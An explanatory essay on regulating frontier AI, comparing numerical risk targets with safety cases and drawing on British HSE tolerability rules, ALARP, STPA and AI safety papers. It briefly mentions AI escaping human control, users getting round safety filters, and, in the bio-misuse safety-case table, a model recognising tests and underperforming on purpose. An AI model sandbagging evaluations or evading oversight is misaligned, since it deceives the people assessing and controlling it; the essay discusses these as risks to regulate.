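# Numerical Risk Targets or Demonstrated Understanding: How to Regulate Frontier AI When Failure Rates Are Unknown

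## Two ways to require safety

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. Governments have begun to write safety rules for the developers of these models, and they have to decide what a developer must show before a regulator will treat its model as safe enough. One option is a numerical risk target, which requires the developer to show that the probability of a given harm is below a stated figure. The other is demonstrated understanding, which requires the developer to show, in an argument that the regulator can challenge, that it knows what could go wrong, how it would happen and why its safeguards would control it. Regulators of older dangerous industries have used both for decades. Much of the vocabulary comes from those industries, and a good deal of it from Britain.

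### Hazard, risk and probability

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of workplace safety, distinguishes a hazard, which is a source of possible harm, from a risk, which is the chance that the harm will reach someone in some specified way. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) gives the example of a flammable substance in storage. The substance stays flammable whatever its owner does, but the risk of an explosion falls if the owner keeps less of it or builds a better tank. In the same way, an AI model's ability to help design a pathogen is a hazard. The risk depends on who can use the model, what safeguards are in place, and what else a user would need to cause harm.

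In 1981 two American risk analysts, Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, broke risk down into three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? A full answer is a list of scenarios, each with its own likelihood and severity. To get a single figure, somebody has to pick one scenario or add several together. The figure also has to specify the population it applies to. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) points out that a national average risk of death from hang-gliding would be meaningless, since only people who hang-glide run it. Similarly, an AI failure rate has to be read alongside the amount of use. If a model holds a hundred million conversations a day, a failure rate of one in a million per conversation means a hundred failures a day.

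A probability can be an observed frequency or a degree of belief, meaning how confident a well-informed person should be given the evidence. HSE's figure of 1 in 10 million for the yearly chance of death by lightning is a frequency, which anyone can check against the death records. In its 1992 revision of the nuclear document, HSE also put the chance of a large radioactive release from a modern British power station well below 1 in 100,000 a year. No such station has run long enough for anyone to observe that rate, so engineers calculated it from the failure rates of components and used judgement for things they could not count, such as an operator misreading the state of the plant. HSE called its figures "unavoidably broad estimates". Much of the dispute over numerical targets is about whether such an estimate deserves the authority that people readily give to a count.

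### Prescriptive and goal-setting rules

A prescriptive rule specifies the means, such as fitting a particular guard or testing a valve every six months. A goal-setting rule specifies the result and leaves the means to the company. Britain moved decisively towards goal-setting with the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. A committee under Lord Robens had concluded that continually adding detailed regulations and inspectors could not keep workers safe, and that the people who create risks should have the main responsibility for controlling them. According to HSE's current account of its approach, however, the law still sets specific requirements for some dangerous activities, and companies need HSE's consent before starting certain others.

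*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies a closely related distinction to frontier AI and treats it as a spectrum from broad principles to specific rules. A requirement that AI systems "should be safe and secure" is near the first end, and a requirement that developers train their models with one named technique is near the second. Specific rules give developers certainty and are easier to enforce, but they become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking. Broad principles adapt better but cost more to enforce. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with principles under close oversight and adding rules as knowledge grows.

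Numerical targets and requirements to demonstrate understanding both set goals rather than prescribe methods, but they differ in what counts as proof. A rule that a plant's neighbours must face less than a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of death leaves the operator free to choose how to meet it, as does a rule that the operator must show it understands and controls its hazards.

Under a numerical target, the company provides an estimate of the risk, and the regulator judges whether the estimate is below the limit and whether to believe it. If the company must demonstrate understanding instead, it explains why the system is safe, and the regulator looks for a hazard that the company missed or a safeguard that would not work as described. Companies usually present this explanation in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given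 setting. In British waters, an oil or gas operator commits an offence if it runs an installation without a safety case that the regulator has accepted. HSE's *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005 (SI 2005/3117) Post Implementation Review* (2020) calls this a goal-setting regime, because those who create the risks must show that they have assessed and controlled them.

A company can have one kind of proof without the other. It might have a record of very few failures for a machine that nobody can explain, or a thorough explanation of a new machine that has no record yet.

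### The British tolerability framework

British regulators have used both kinds of proof inside one scheme since the 1980s. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had chaired the public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. HSE did so in 1988, revised them in 1992 after Michael Barnes's inquiry into a proposed station at Hinkley Point, and later extended the approach to workplace risks generally. HSE distinguishes "tolerable" from "acceptable". People tolerate a risk when they put up with it for some benefit, trusting that somebody has it under control and will keep reducing it where possible.

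The framework divides risks into three regions. The top region contains intolerable risks, which no ordinary benefit can justify. The bottom region contains broadly acceptable risks, which are so small that the regulator need not press for improvements as long as the precautions stay in place. If an activity's risk falls between the two, a company may continue only if it has made the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE gave each boundary a figure, expressed as one person's yearly chance of death.

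| What the figure marks | Yearly chance of death | A familiar risk of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| Most that a substantial group of workers should bear | 1 in 1,000 | Work in high-risk jobs within industries such as mining |
| Most that any member of the public should bear from one large industrial plant | 1 in 10,000 | Death in a traffic accident |
| Benchmark for members of the public near a new nuclear power station | 1 in 100,000 | A fatal accident at work in the very safest industries |
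| Top of the broadly acceptable region | 1 in 1 million | Electrocution at home |

These numbers are conventions based on records of actual deaths rather than on a theory. HSE set its limit for workers at the top of the range of risks that sizeable groups of British workers already ran. It then reasoned that the public should face at most a tenth of that, and noted that the result happened to match the risk of dying on the roads.

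Under the ALARP duty, a company already below the upper limit must keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. It cannot refuse a measure merely because the cost slightly exceeds the benefit. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE's guidance for its inspectors of hazardous sites, gives rough multipliers. Inspectors divide the cost of a measure by the number of deaths it should prevent, then compare the result with a standard value for preventing one death, about £1 million in the guidance. A company should expect to pay at least that value, and possibly twice as much, for risks close to broadly acceptable, and at least ten times that value at the edge of the intolerable region.

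Suppose a chemical plant has a 2 in 10,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill ten workers, and a new valve would halve that chance. Over thirty years the valve would prevent, on average, 10 × 1/10,000 × 30 = 0.03 deaths. If it costs £90,000, that is £3 million per death prevented, or three times the standard value. The operator would have to fit the valve if the risk were near the intolerable boundary, but could probably decline if it were near the bottom of the range. However, HSE warns that estimates of how often an accident will happen may be uncertain by a factor of ten or more. If the explosion is ten times likelier than the engineers think, the cost per death prevented falls to 0.3 times the standard value, and the valve is well worth fitting. If it is ten times less likely, the cost rises to 30 times the standard value, and almost nobody would ask for the valve.

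Inspectors therefore begin with established good practice, which HSE expects as a minimum whatever the risk estimate, rather than with this arithmetic. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* adds that where the possible consequences are severe, inspectors should give more weight to sound engineering and operational practice. Beyond that minimum, an operator has to answer two questions, which HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn guide for major chemical sites, puts as "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" To answer the first, the operator has to search systematically for the plant's hazards, which requires understanding the plant. The second may require a calculation, which should be more thorough the closer the risk is to the intolerable line. The scheme therefore uses numbers to set its outer limits, and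 between those limits the operator has to argue about particular hazards and measures.

The figures in the table describe the danger to one person. HSE treats the danger that a large accident poses to society separately, because a disaster also destroys property, makes land unusable and disrupts political life. It conceded that any attempt to add up such losses would "beg many questions", and by 2001 it had proposed numerical criteria only for very limited categories of risk, chiefly deaths. The AI harms that worry people most, such as an engineered pandemic, are dangers to whole societies, so regulators can't simply borrow the British figures for them.

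The gross disproportion test is now in dispute. In 2011 a judge in Britain's highest court called it "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording" (Burges Salmon, *A proportionate approach to health safety risk*). *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), a review for the prime minister, proposed replacing it with a test of what is proportionate. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation and leave the tolerability framework unchanged. An expert panel was to clarify by June 2026 how the nuclear industry should apply the framework's terms. At the end of September, clarifications of the risk definitions were more than 90 days late, according to *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026).

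### Three uses of a number

People who argue about numerical targets often mean different things by them. A number can be a binding limit, like HSE's 1 in 10,000 for the public. A plant above that limit must reduce its risk or close, even if the expense ruins the operator. A number can also be a goal that guides the regulator when it writes standards and judges new designs, like the 1 in 100,000 benchmark. HSE generally expects new nuclear stations to meet that benchmark, but an older station does not have to close just because it misses it. Or a number can be one piece of evidence, like the estimate for the valve, which an inspector weighs alongside good practice and engineering judgement.

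A figure proposed for one use can be adopted for another. Barnes proposed 1 in 100,000 as the limit of acceptable risk to the public at Hinkley Point. HSE kept its own limit ten times higher and adopted the Barnes figure as the benchmark. Barnes also proposed that the average risk to a plant's workers should not exceed 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE judged that figure more suitable as a check for managers, because the average depends on which workers are counted. An operator could lower it without making anyone safer by including office staff who never go near the reactor.

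A numerical target can become a requirement in practice without anyone deciding that it should. The UK government complains that official nuclear guidance sets a target dose to the public of 0.02 millisieverts (a unit of radiation dose) a year, when the average person in Britain receives 2.6 from all sources. It says regulators following this target demand expensive upgrades with no benefit to health. The government wants reactors built faster, which gives it a reason to find the figure too strict. But the effect it describes is plausible, because inspectors and companies will follow a number once it is in the guidance, whatever its intended purpose.

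This confusion harms debates about AI. The objection that no developer can prove its model has less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe is reasonable against a binding limit, but weak against a rough estimate offered as evidence. Similarly, showing that rough estimates help a company think more clearly does not show that a regulator should license models based on them.

### Why frontier AI is a hard case

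The British scheme relies on death records, measured failure rates and decades of good practice, and frontier AI has little of any of these. Schuett and colleagues assume that its risks are poorly understood and change fast, that many safety practices are still at an early stage, and that regulators lack both expertise and access to information. HSE described a milder version of the problem in 2001, when it wrote that the risks from new technologies such as biotechnology can be very hard to define even at the limits of scientific knowledge, and that controls should then err on the side of safety. Both approaches are harder to apply as a result, because a numerical target requires a developer to estimate the frequency of disasters that have never happened, while demonstrating understanding requires it to explain a system whose behaviour emerged from training on data rather than from code engineers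 wrote. The two sides disagree about whether anyone can credibly estimate the probability that a frontier AI system will fail badly, whether anyone can yet show that they understand such a system well enough for this to count as proof, and how well each approach worked in the industries that have already tried it.

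## The case for numerical risk targets

Engineers already calculate the chance of a serious accident for nuclear reactors and airliners. Supporters of numerical risk targets want frontier AI developers to do the same, partly because the calculation is useful and partly because these companies currently decide how much risk everyone else bears.

### From a limit to a verdict

Regulators who use numerical targets first set a tolerable frequency for a particular harm, such as a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of an AI-assisted biological attack that kills 1,000 people. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines how other industries choose such figures. Some regulators, like Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), start from the risks people already run. Most seem to copy another industry or country, and a few weigh costs against benefits. Perhaps because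 of this copying, many regulators use the same limit for the death of one person, 1 in a million a year. Limits for large accidents vary far more. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, they range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. Some regulators also tighten the limit faster than the death toll rises. Dutch nuclear guidance, for example, requires an accident with 100 deaths to be 100 times less likely than one with 10.

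The regulator also has to say what counts towards the figure. A limit on harm within twelve months of release would exclude harm from a weapon that takes three years to build. A limit on harm in one country would exclude most of the victims of a service used worldwide. Unless the rule says which effects count, a company could be held responsible for every indirect consequence of its product.

Next, the regulator divides the limit among the sources of the harm. American rocket launches once had three separate limits of 30 in a million, for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. The launch regulator later replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which is roughly their sum. For AI, the regulator would have to divide the limit among companies as well as kinds of accident. If a society tolerates 5 in 100,000 a year and five companies sell comparable models, each company might get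 1 in 100,000.

The developer then maps the sequences of events that could lead to the harm. An event tree starts from an initiating event and works forwards. For example, a pump stops, the backup starts or fails to start, and the operator notices or doesn't. Each branch has a probability, and multiplying along a path gives the chance of reaching its end. A fault tree works backwards from the accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Engineers multiply the probabilities of failures that must happen together and add the probabilities of failures that would each be enough alone. Adding is accurate as long as the probabilities are small.

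Multiplying failure rates can make a system look much safer than it is if the failures are not independent. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, state that if each of two redundant components fails at most once in *n* uses, and they fail independently, both fail together at most once in *n*² uses. Suppose a company screens users' requests with one filter and the model's answers with another, and each misses 1 dangerous exchange in 100. If the filters fail independently, both should miss the same exchange 1 time in 10,000. But if the same trick gets past both filters, the real figure is closer to 1 in 100.

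Finally, the developer has to decide whether to compare the limit with the average estimate or with the upper end of its confidence interval. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) describe both options in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. If the interval overlaps the limit, they want a larger study before anyone concludes that the model is safe.

### A worked example

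The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose that each year 20 groups worldwide seriously attempt a biological attack that would kill at least 1,000 people. A group has to complete four steps, and the probability of completing each step assumes that the group has completed the earlier ones.

| Step | Chance without the model | Chance with the model's help |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a workable plan | 10 in 100 | 20 in 100 |
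| Obtains the materials | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Produces the agent | 2 in 100 | 3 in 100 |
| Releases it effectively | 5 in 100 | 5 in 100 |
| Completes all four | 1 in a million | 3 in a million |

The model's help therefore adds 2 in a million to a group's chance of success. Suppose also that the company's safeguards stop nine groups in ten from getting that help. The added risk is then 20 × 1/10 × 2 in a million, or 4 in a million a year. The company's share of the national limit is 10 in a million (1 in 100,000), so the model passes.

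Then somebody publishes a reliable way round the safeguards, and all 20 groups get the model's help. The added risk rises tenfold to 40 in a million, four times the limit, although the model's capabilities haven't changed. The risk rises by the same amount if the safeguards hold but there are 200 groups rather than 20. Raman and colleagues argue that some thresholds should ignore safeguards because users can so easily get round them, and under that rule this model would have failed from the start.

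The company might admit to knowing only that between 1 group in 50 and 1 in 2 will get past its safeguards. The added risk would then be between 0.8 and 20 in a million. The best estimate is still within the limit, but the upper end is twice the limit, so whether the company meets the limit depends on which figure the regulator uses.

### Total and marginal risk

Even without AI, the 20 groups in the example create a total risk of 20 in a million a year, twice the company's limit. If the limit applied to total risk, no model could pass, even one that helped nobody. For harms that exist without AI, Koessler and colleagues therefore prefer to measure marginal risk, the increase that the model causes. For a harm that only AI can cause, such as a model escaping its developer's control, marginal and total risk are equal. They also want the increase stated in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in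 deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Marginal risk is measured against a baseline, and the choice of baseline can decide the result. If a rival's model already gives attackers the same help, a new model adds almost no risk, and its developer can justify releasing it. The rival can reason the same way about its next model. Koessler and colleagues worry that each company would behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Raman and colleagues call comparison with existing models a "slippery slope", especially for open-weight models, which anyone can download and the developer can't withdraw. If a company releases ten models in a row, each adding 4 in a million to the risk from the one before, each passes on marginal risk, but together they add 40 in a million.

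A fixed baseline, such as the risk in a particular year before these models existed, would stop the drift. But the regulator would also have to stop a latecomer from offering something that criminals can already get elsewhere, which protects nobody. Neither baseline is clearly right, but the regulator has to pick one before the first estimate arrives, or each company will pick the one that suits it.

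### Proposals for frontier AI

Governments and companies can set thresholds in terms of the computing power used in training, the model's capabilities, or risk itself. Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. Capabilities are a better guide, though a capable model does little harm if the people who would misuse it can't reach it or lack the other things they need. Koessler and colleagues think thresholds should in principle be based on risk, but that risk is the hardest of the three to measure. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. In the worked example, if the safeguards held, the added risk would reach the limit once the model multiplied a group's chance of success by six. The company would look for tests that show when a model is approaching that level of help,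 and set its capability threshold there.

They are cautious about going further because data is scarce and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know about terrorists. They say that risk thresholds should, for now, "inform", but not "determine", decisions. Crossing a threshold might require the company to notify its board or the regulator, or to run more tests, but it would not automatically block the release. So even the most detailed argument for AI risk thresholds does not yet recommend them as binding limits.

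Raman and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, want "good, not perfect" thresholds now, set well below the level at which harm becomes severe. They reject the idea that any benefit could justify an intolerable risk. However, most of their recommended thresholds describe capabilities. For example, a model crosses the threshold for biological and similar weapons if it is substantially more useful to an attacker than the internet and technical manuals. Where they sketch numerical versions, they write "x%" and don't propose a figure.

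*Affirmative safety* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a regulator list the categories of risk and set a maximum probability for each, which developers would have to show they were below. Its illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons and for widespread loss of control, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that threatens democracy or national security, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. The paper's table gives no period for any of these limits. This is a serious gap, because 1 in 100,000 a year is a very different limit from 1 in 100,000 per model for a company that releases several models a year.

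Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wants a far stricter limit for extinction. In testimony reported by PC Gamer, he said the human race would accept a risk closer to 1 in 100 million a year. According to *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he reasons that if people accept a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of a nuclear meltdown, the limit for extinction must be ten to a hundred times lower. He concluded that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

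Russell compares his limit with risk figures from company heads, including 10% from Sundar Pichai of Google and 25% from Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Their figures are overall chances with no time period, while Russell's limit is yearly. Spread evenly over ten years, a 10% chance is about 1% a year, a million times the upper end of his range. The gap would be wide over almost any period. But both sides of the comparison are opinions, since the executives did not calculate their figures and Russell did not calculate how much worse extinction is than a meltdown.

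Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants AI companies to calculate the probability that powerful AI will escape human control. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Tegmark and three students call this probability the "Compton constant". They treat oversight as a contest between an AI and a weaker overseer, and estimate the overseer's chance of winning. They also point out that the danger accumulates with each new system. If each has a 1% chance of escaping, the chance of keeping control of a hundred in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. They say the method needs more realistic tests before its results can be applied to real systems.

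The name comes from Arthur Compton, a physicist on the wartime atomic bomb project, who supposedly accepted the first test because the calculated chance of igniting the atmosphere was low enough. Accounts of the figure differ by a factor of about ninety, which is a problem for the best-known example of a computed limit on catastrophe. Tegmark's paper, which calls the story apocryphal, gives 3 in 100,000. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* gives slightly less than 1 in 3 million, from a 1959 interview. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, by a former ExxonMobil engineer, reports that Compton was ready to quit if the chance was above 3 in a million. Compton's colleagues did understand the physics well, but AI developers have no comparable understanding on which to base their calculation.

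Khlaaf and West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, also want numerical thresholds. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, they call talk of extinction speculative and argue that it helps companies avoid thresholds that already exist. Engineers who build safety equipment, for example, assign each device a safety integrity level based on how often it fails when needed. A device at the lowest level fails between 1 and 10 times in 100, and one at the highest level between 1 and 10 times in 100,000. AI companies instead promise that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", without defining catastrophe or giving a probability, which Khlaaf and West call "safety revisionism". They also object that Google DeepMind's safety framework uses a safety case to set a target. They think the target should be set first, through public deliberation,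 and the safety case should then show that the system meets it.

On that scale, the safeguards in the worked example, which fail for one group in ten, would barely qualify for the lowest level. The comparison is rough because the scale was meant for equipment that breaks down, not for filters that clever people attack. Khlaaf and West would add that a level means something only for a particular system in a particular use, such as choosing military targets, and that no test of a general-purpose model can establish safety in the abstract. Their complaint about vagueness is fair, but a regulator who accepted the rest of their argument could set limits only for particular applications and would have no obvious way to limit the risk from releasing a general model to the public.

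Dalrymple and colleagues, including Russell and Tegmark, want developers to design AI systems so that their probability of causing harm has a provable bound. This takes three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification or puts an upper limit on the chance that it won't. The specification would include society's limit on risk, ideally chosen by collective deliberation.

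They compare AI with early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% a decade. The weak point of the programme is the world model. A proof that an AI will not help to cause an epidemic covers only the routes to an epidemic that somebody has thought of and included in the world model. If the programme worked, though, the bound would be based on knowledge of how the system behaves, which is much better than a guess about a model that nobody understands.

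### Why put a number on it?

The best argument for numerical targets is that the public should decide how much danger it will accept. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge, saving five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would refuse, and a driver who jumped without asking would be doing something worse. A company that believes its product might kill everyone and builds it anyway is in roughly that driver's position. Koessler and colleagues argue that the regulator has better incentives and more right to set the limit, because a developer collects the profits while other people bear much of the risk. Khlaaf and West take the principle from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy technologists should only measure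 the risk, and elected governments should decide whether to accept it.

The public can also make this choice without a number. Parliament could ban a product, or require a safeguard whatever the risk. The advantage of a number is that people can see what they have agreed to. But according to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of a discussion at the 2025 AI summit in Paris, participants warned that a precise probability can conceal the value judgements behind it. These include how to count future generations and how many injuries equal a death. A legislature that adopts a figure without hearing how those questions were settled still leaves the decision to the experts.

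Targets set in advance also make it harder for a company to change its mind about how much risk is acceptable. Once a model is finished and a rival is about to release its own, almost any risk can look tolerable. Koessler and colleagues admit that a company that can't change the limit may be tempted to lower its risk estimate instead. In the worked example, it would only have to assume 5 attackers instead of 20, and few outsiders could prove that assumption wrong. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, and that separate assessors each estimate a single step without seeing the total. That would make it harder to manipulate the result, though the company would still choose the steps and probably the assessors.

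A common unit also lets people compare risks. Suppose a company sets one capability threshold for cyberattacks and another for biological weapons. Without estimates, it can't know whether one threshold allows a hundred times more expected deaths than the other, or whether its safety staff are working on the wrong problem. The engineer writing for MIRI gives an example from ordinary industry, where a refinery estimates each risk before and after a proposed fix to see how much the fix would reduce it. In the oil industry, the highest risk that companies routinely accept from a single source is roughly a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of one death. As of December 2025, the engineer knew of no major AI lab that had published an estimate of the risk remaining after its safeguards. Koessler and colleagues concede, however, that this benefit comes from making estimates, so a company could compare its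 risks without setting any limit.

Finally, calculating a risk makes people state assumptions they would otherwise make without noticing. A company that releases a model because it gives attackers only modest help is already assuming something about how many attackers there are and what else stands in their way. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies mostly considered whether a capability could lead to disaster and gave little attention to how likely that was. A company that writes out the steps has to estimate that likelihood, and an outsider can then object that the figure of 20 groups is absurd or that the safeguards will last only a week. In the worked example, the disagreements that matter most are about the safeguards and the number of attackers, so an expert who spent a month refining the estimate for a later step might be wasting time.

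This last argument holds even if the final figure is poor, because the value comes from working it out. But a regulator needs some confidence that the figure is close to the truth before using it to decide whether a company may release a model. At the Paris discussion, some participants doubted that AI could borrow precise limits from nuclear power and aviation, partly because it has so many uses. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. That is a good reason to start the work early, but the early numbers may still be unreliable.

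### A survey of experts

Experts seem to like risk thresholds in principle but distrust them as rules. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi et al., 2025) reports the views of 166 people from universities, companies, governments and civil society. Researchers at Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI invited 379 experts in autumn 2024 and asked them to rate their agreement with 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

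| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay below a risk threshold | 1.44 |
| The lack of reliable ways to estimate risk is a problem | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions to deploy a model | 1.22 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics and others should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
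| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Nearly a third of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical. The average response on whether crossing a risk threshold should automatically block a model's deployment was 0.00. Respondents agreed much more strongly, with an average of 1.49, that a company should examine the model further before deploying it. This is close to the position of Koessler and colleagues, which is perhaps unsurprising, since Schuett worked on both the survey and their paper, and the questionnaire drew on similar ideas.

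Respondents from companies were less supportive of tying capability thresholds to risk thresholds, averaging −0.08 against 0.70 for everyone else. The survey had no question on whether thresholds are a good way to govern AI, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that its questions may have implied that they are. Support for thresholds in general may therefore be inflated. The doubts about the estimates are harder to dismiss, because respondents expressed them even though the questionnaire assumed thresholds would be used.

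## The case for demonstrated understanding

A risk estimate can be below the limit because nobody thought of the accident that later happens. Supporters of demonstrated understanding therefore want the regulator to examine how the developer searched for hazards, usually by reviewing a safety case. Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Other industries followed after disasters of their own, such as the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes these changes as part of the shift to goal-setting rules.

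### Finding the hazards

The developer starts by describing the system and where people will use it, because the same machine can be safe in one place and dangerous in another. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home, the robot works beside frail people who move unpredictably, so it has to limit the force it uses. In a factory, the people most at risk are probably the maintenance staff, who need a way to switch off its autonomy before they approach. For an AI model, the description covers who can use it, through what service, with what safeguards and for how long.

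The developer then searches for hazards. In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team goes through the design part by part and considers how each part could depart from what its designers intended. For a cooling pipe, the team would consider no flow, too little flow and reverse flow. It would work out the possible causes and consequences of each, and whether an operator would notice. For a filter that blocks dangerous requests to an AI model, the team might consider what happens if it blocks nothing, blocks too late, or blocks only part of an answer.

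System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, is a newer method for finding possible accidents in which nothing breaks. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who helped develop it, explains the need for it in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026). HAZOP, fault trees and standard risk calculations assume that accidents come from failing components or from conditions that drift out of range. But software doesn't wear out, and it usually contributes to an accident by doing what its designers intended in a situation where that is unsafe. STPA therefore treats safety as a problem of control.

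The analysts list the losses they want to avoid and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of controllers, each of which gives commands and receives feedback. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), a controller can be a person, a team, a computer program or an AI agent. For every command, the analysts consider how it could become dangerous. The controller might fail to give the command, give it when it does harm, give it at the wrong time, or stop too soon, as a diagram in Thomas's *STPA Introduction* (2020) shows. Finally, the analysts work out why each of these might happen.

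Suppose a company's safety team can suspend a model that is helping attackers. The team might never suspend it, suspend it while a hospital depends on it, suspend it a week late, or restore it before engineers have fixed the problem. It might be a week late because its dashboard counts only the requests that a filter blocked. The filter, the dashboard and the team would all be working as designed, so their failure rates would not reveal the problem. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) warns that bad timing could be especially hard to overcome, because AI and its human controllers can work at such different speeds. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) turns one such hazard into a requirement that safeguards and oversight match or exceed the model's actual capabilities at all times.

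The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) reports that, in comparisons, STPA found every accident scenario that older methods found, and many more. But Leveson and Thomas advocate the method, and a longer list of scenarios doesn't necessarily mean fewer accidents. Leveson's 2026 paper describes scientific comparisons as only beginning. Some evidence from AI is encouraging, though. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that other researchers applied STPA to a system that monitors drug prescriptions and to face recognition in criminal justice, and found hazards in both that nobody had recognised.

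### Claims, evidence and doubts

For each hazard, the developer traces the steps that could lead to someone being hurt and identifies what should interrupt them. It then states a top claim, such as that the model is safe enough to offer to the public for a year, and breaks that claim into sub-claims narrow enough to support with evidence. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, insist that the top claim be about the outcome. A developer that shows it used the best available tests has only described its process. It must still explain why passing those tests means the model is safe enough, and the reviewer should assume it isn't until the explanation is convincing.

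The developer also records defeaters, the safety engineering term for doubts that would undermine a claim. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) treat a claim, and every claim that depends on it, as unsupported until someone has refuted each defeater or explicitly accepted it as a remaining risk. Their checklist for AI includes circular reasoning, such as citing a test whose designers assumed that the model lacked the ability in question, and key words that change meaning partway through the argument. They want outsiders to help look for defeaters because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

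The regulator reviews the safety case and may refuse it. Buhl and colleagues note that in nuclear power, petrochemicals and railways, an operator cannot get a licence until the regulator approves its safety case. A regulator that refuses can identify the claim it doesn't accept, and the operator must then improve the argument or the system. For AI, Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could begin by collecting safety cases without the power to block a release, and gain experience reviewing them.

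An approved case covers only the system and setting it describes. Buhl and colleagues' sample case for an AI model allows for a year of improvements in prompting and the software around the model, plus some further training. If the improvements exceed that allowance, the company has to write a new case. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) also calls for outside auditors to keep checking the argument after release and to withdraw the model's certificate if new evidence undermines it.

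### A case about biological misuse

Suppose a company wants to offer a model through its own website for a year. The company's top claim is that the model adds no serious danger of a biological attack, because it isn't capable enough to give an attacker much help. The sub-claims below simplify the structure that Clymer and colleagues propose for this kind of argument. The evidence and the doubts are illustrative.

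| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists have found the main ways an attacker could use the model | A report by biologists and security experts on likely attackers and the help they would want | Attackers combine the model with a specialised biology tool that the report ignored |
| A model that fails the company's tests could not give that help | Biologists' reasons for thinking the tests are easier than the real tasks | The tests cover textbook knowledge, but attackers mainly need help when their work goes wrong |
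| The model fails the tests | A score of 40%, against a danger mark of 50%, after extra training on experts' answers | The model scores higher when it can search the scientific literature |
| The extra training would have brought out any hidden ability | The same training recovered abilities that engineers had deliberately hidden in another model | The model recognises the tests and underperforms on purpose |
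| Nothing will change these results during the year | Secure storage of the model and monthly retests | Somebody steals the model and trains it further |

The top claim depends on all five sub-claims. Suppose a reviewer connects the model to a search engine for scientific papers, and its score rises to 60%. The claim that the model fails the tests is now false, so the top claim is no longer supported. The company could withhold the search engine, but that won't help if attackers can connect their own. It could try to train the knowledge out of the model and test it again. Or it could concede that the model is capable and argue that its safeguards will stop attackers, which would require new evidence about the safeguards.

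The original score of 40% was also uncomfortably close to the danger threshold. Clymer and colleagues want developers to demonstrate a margin of safety, for example by testing the model on easier versions of the dangerous task. If a model fails even the easy versions, finding a better way to use it is less likely to make it dangerous.

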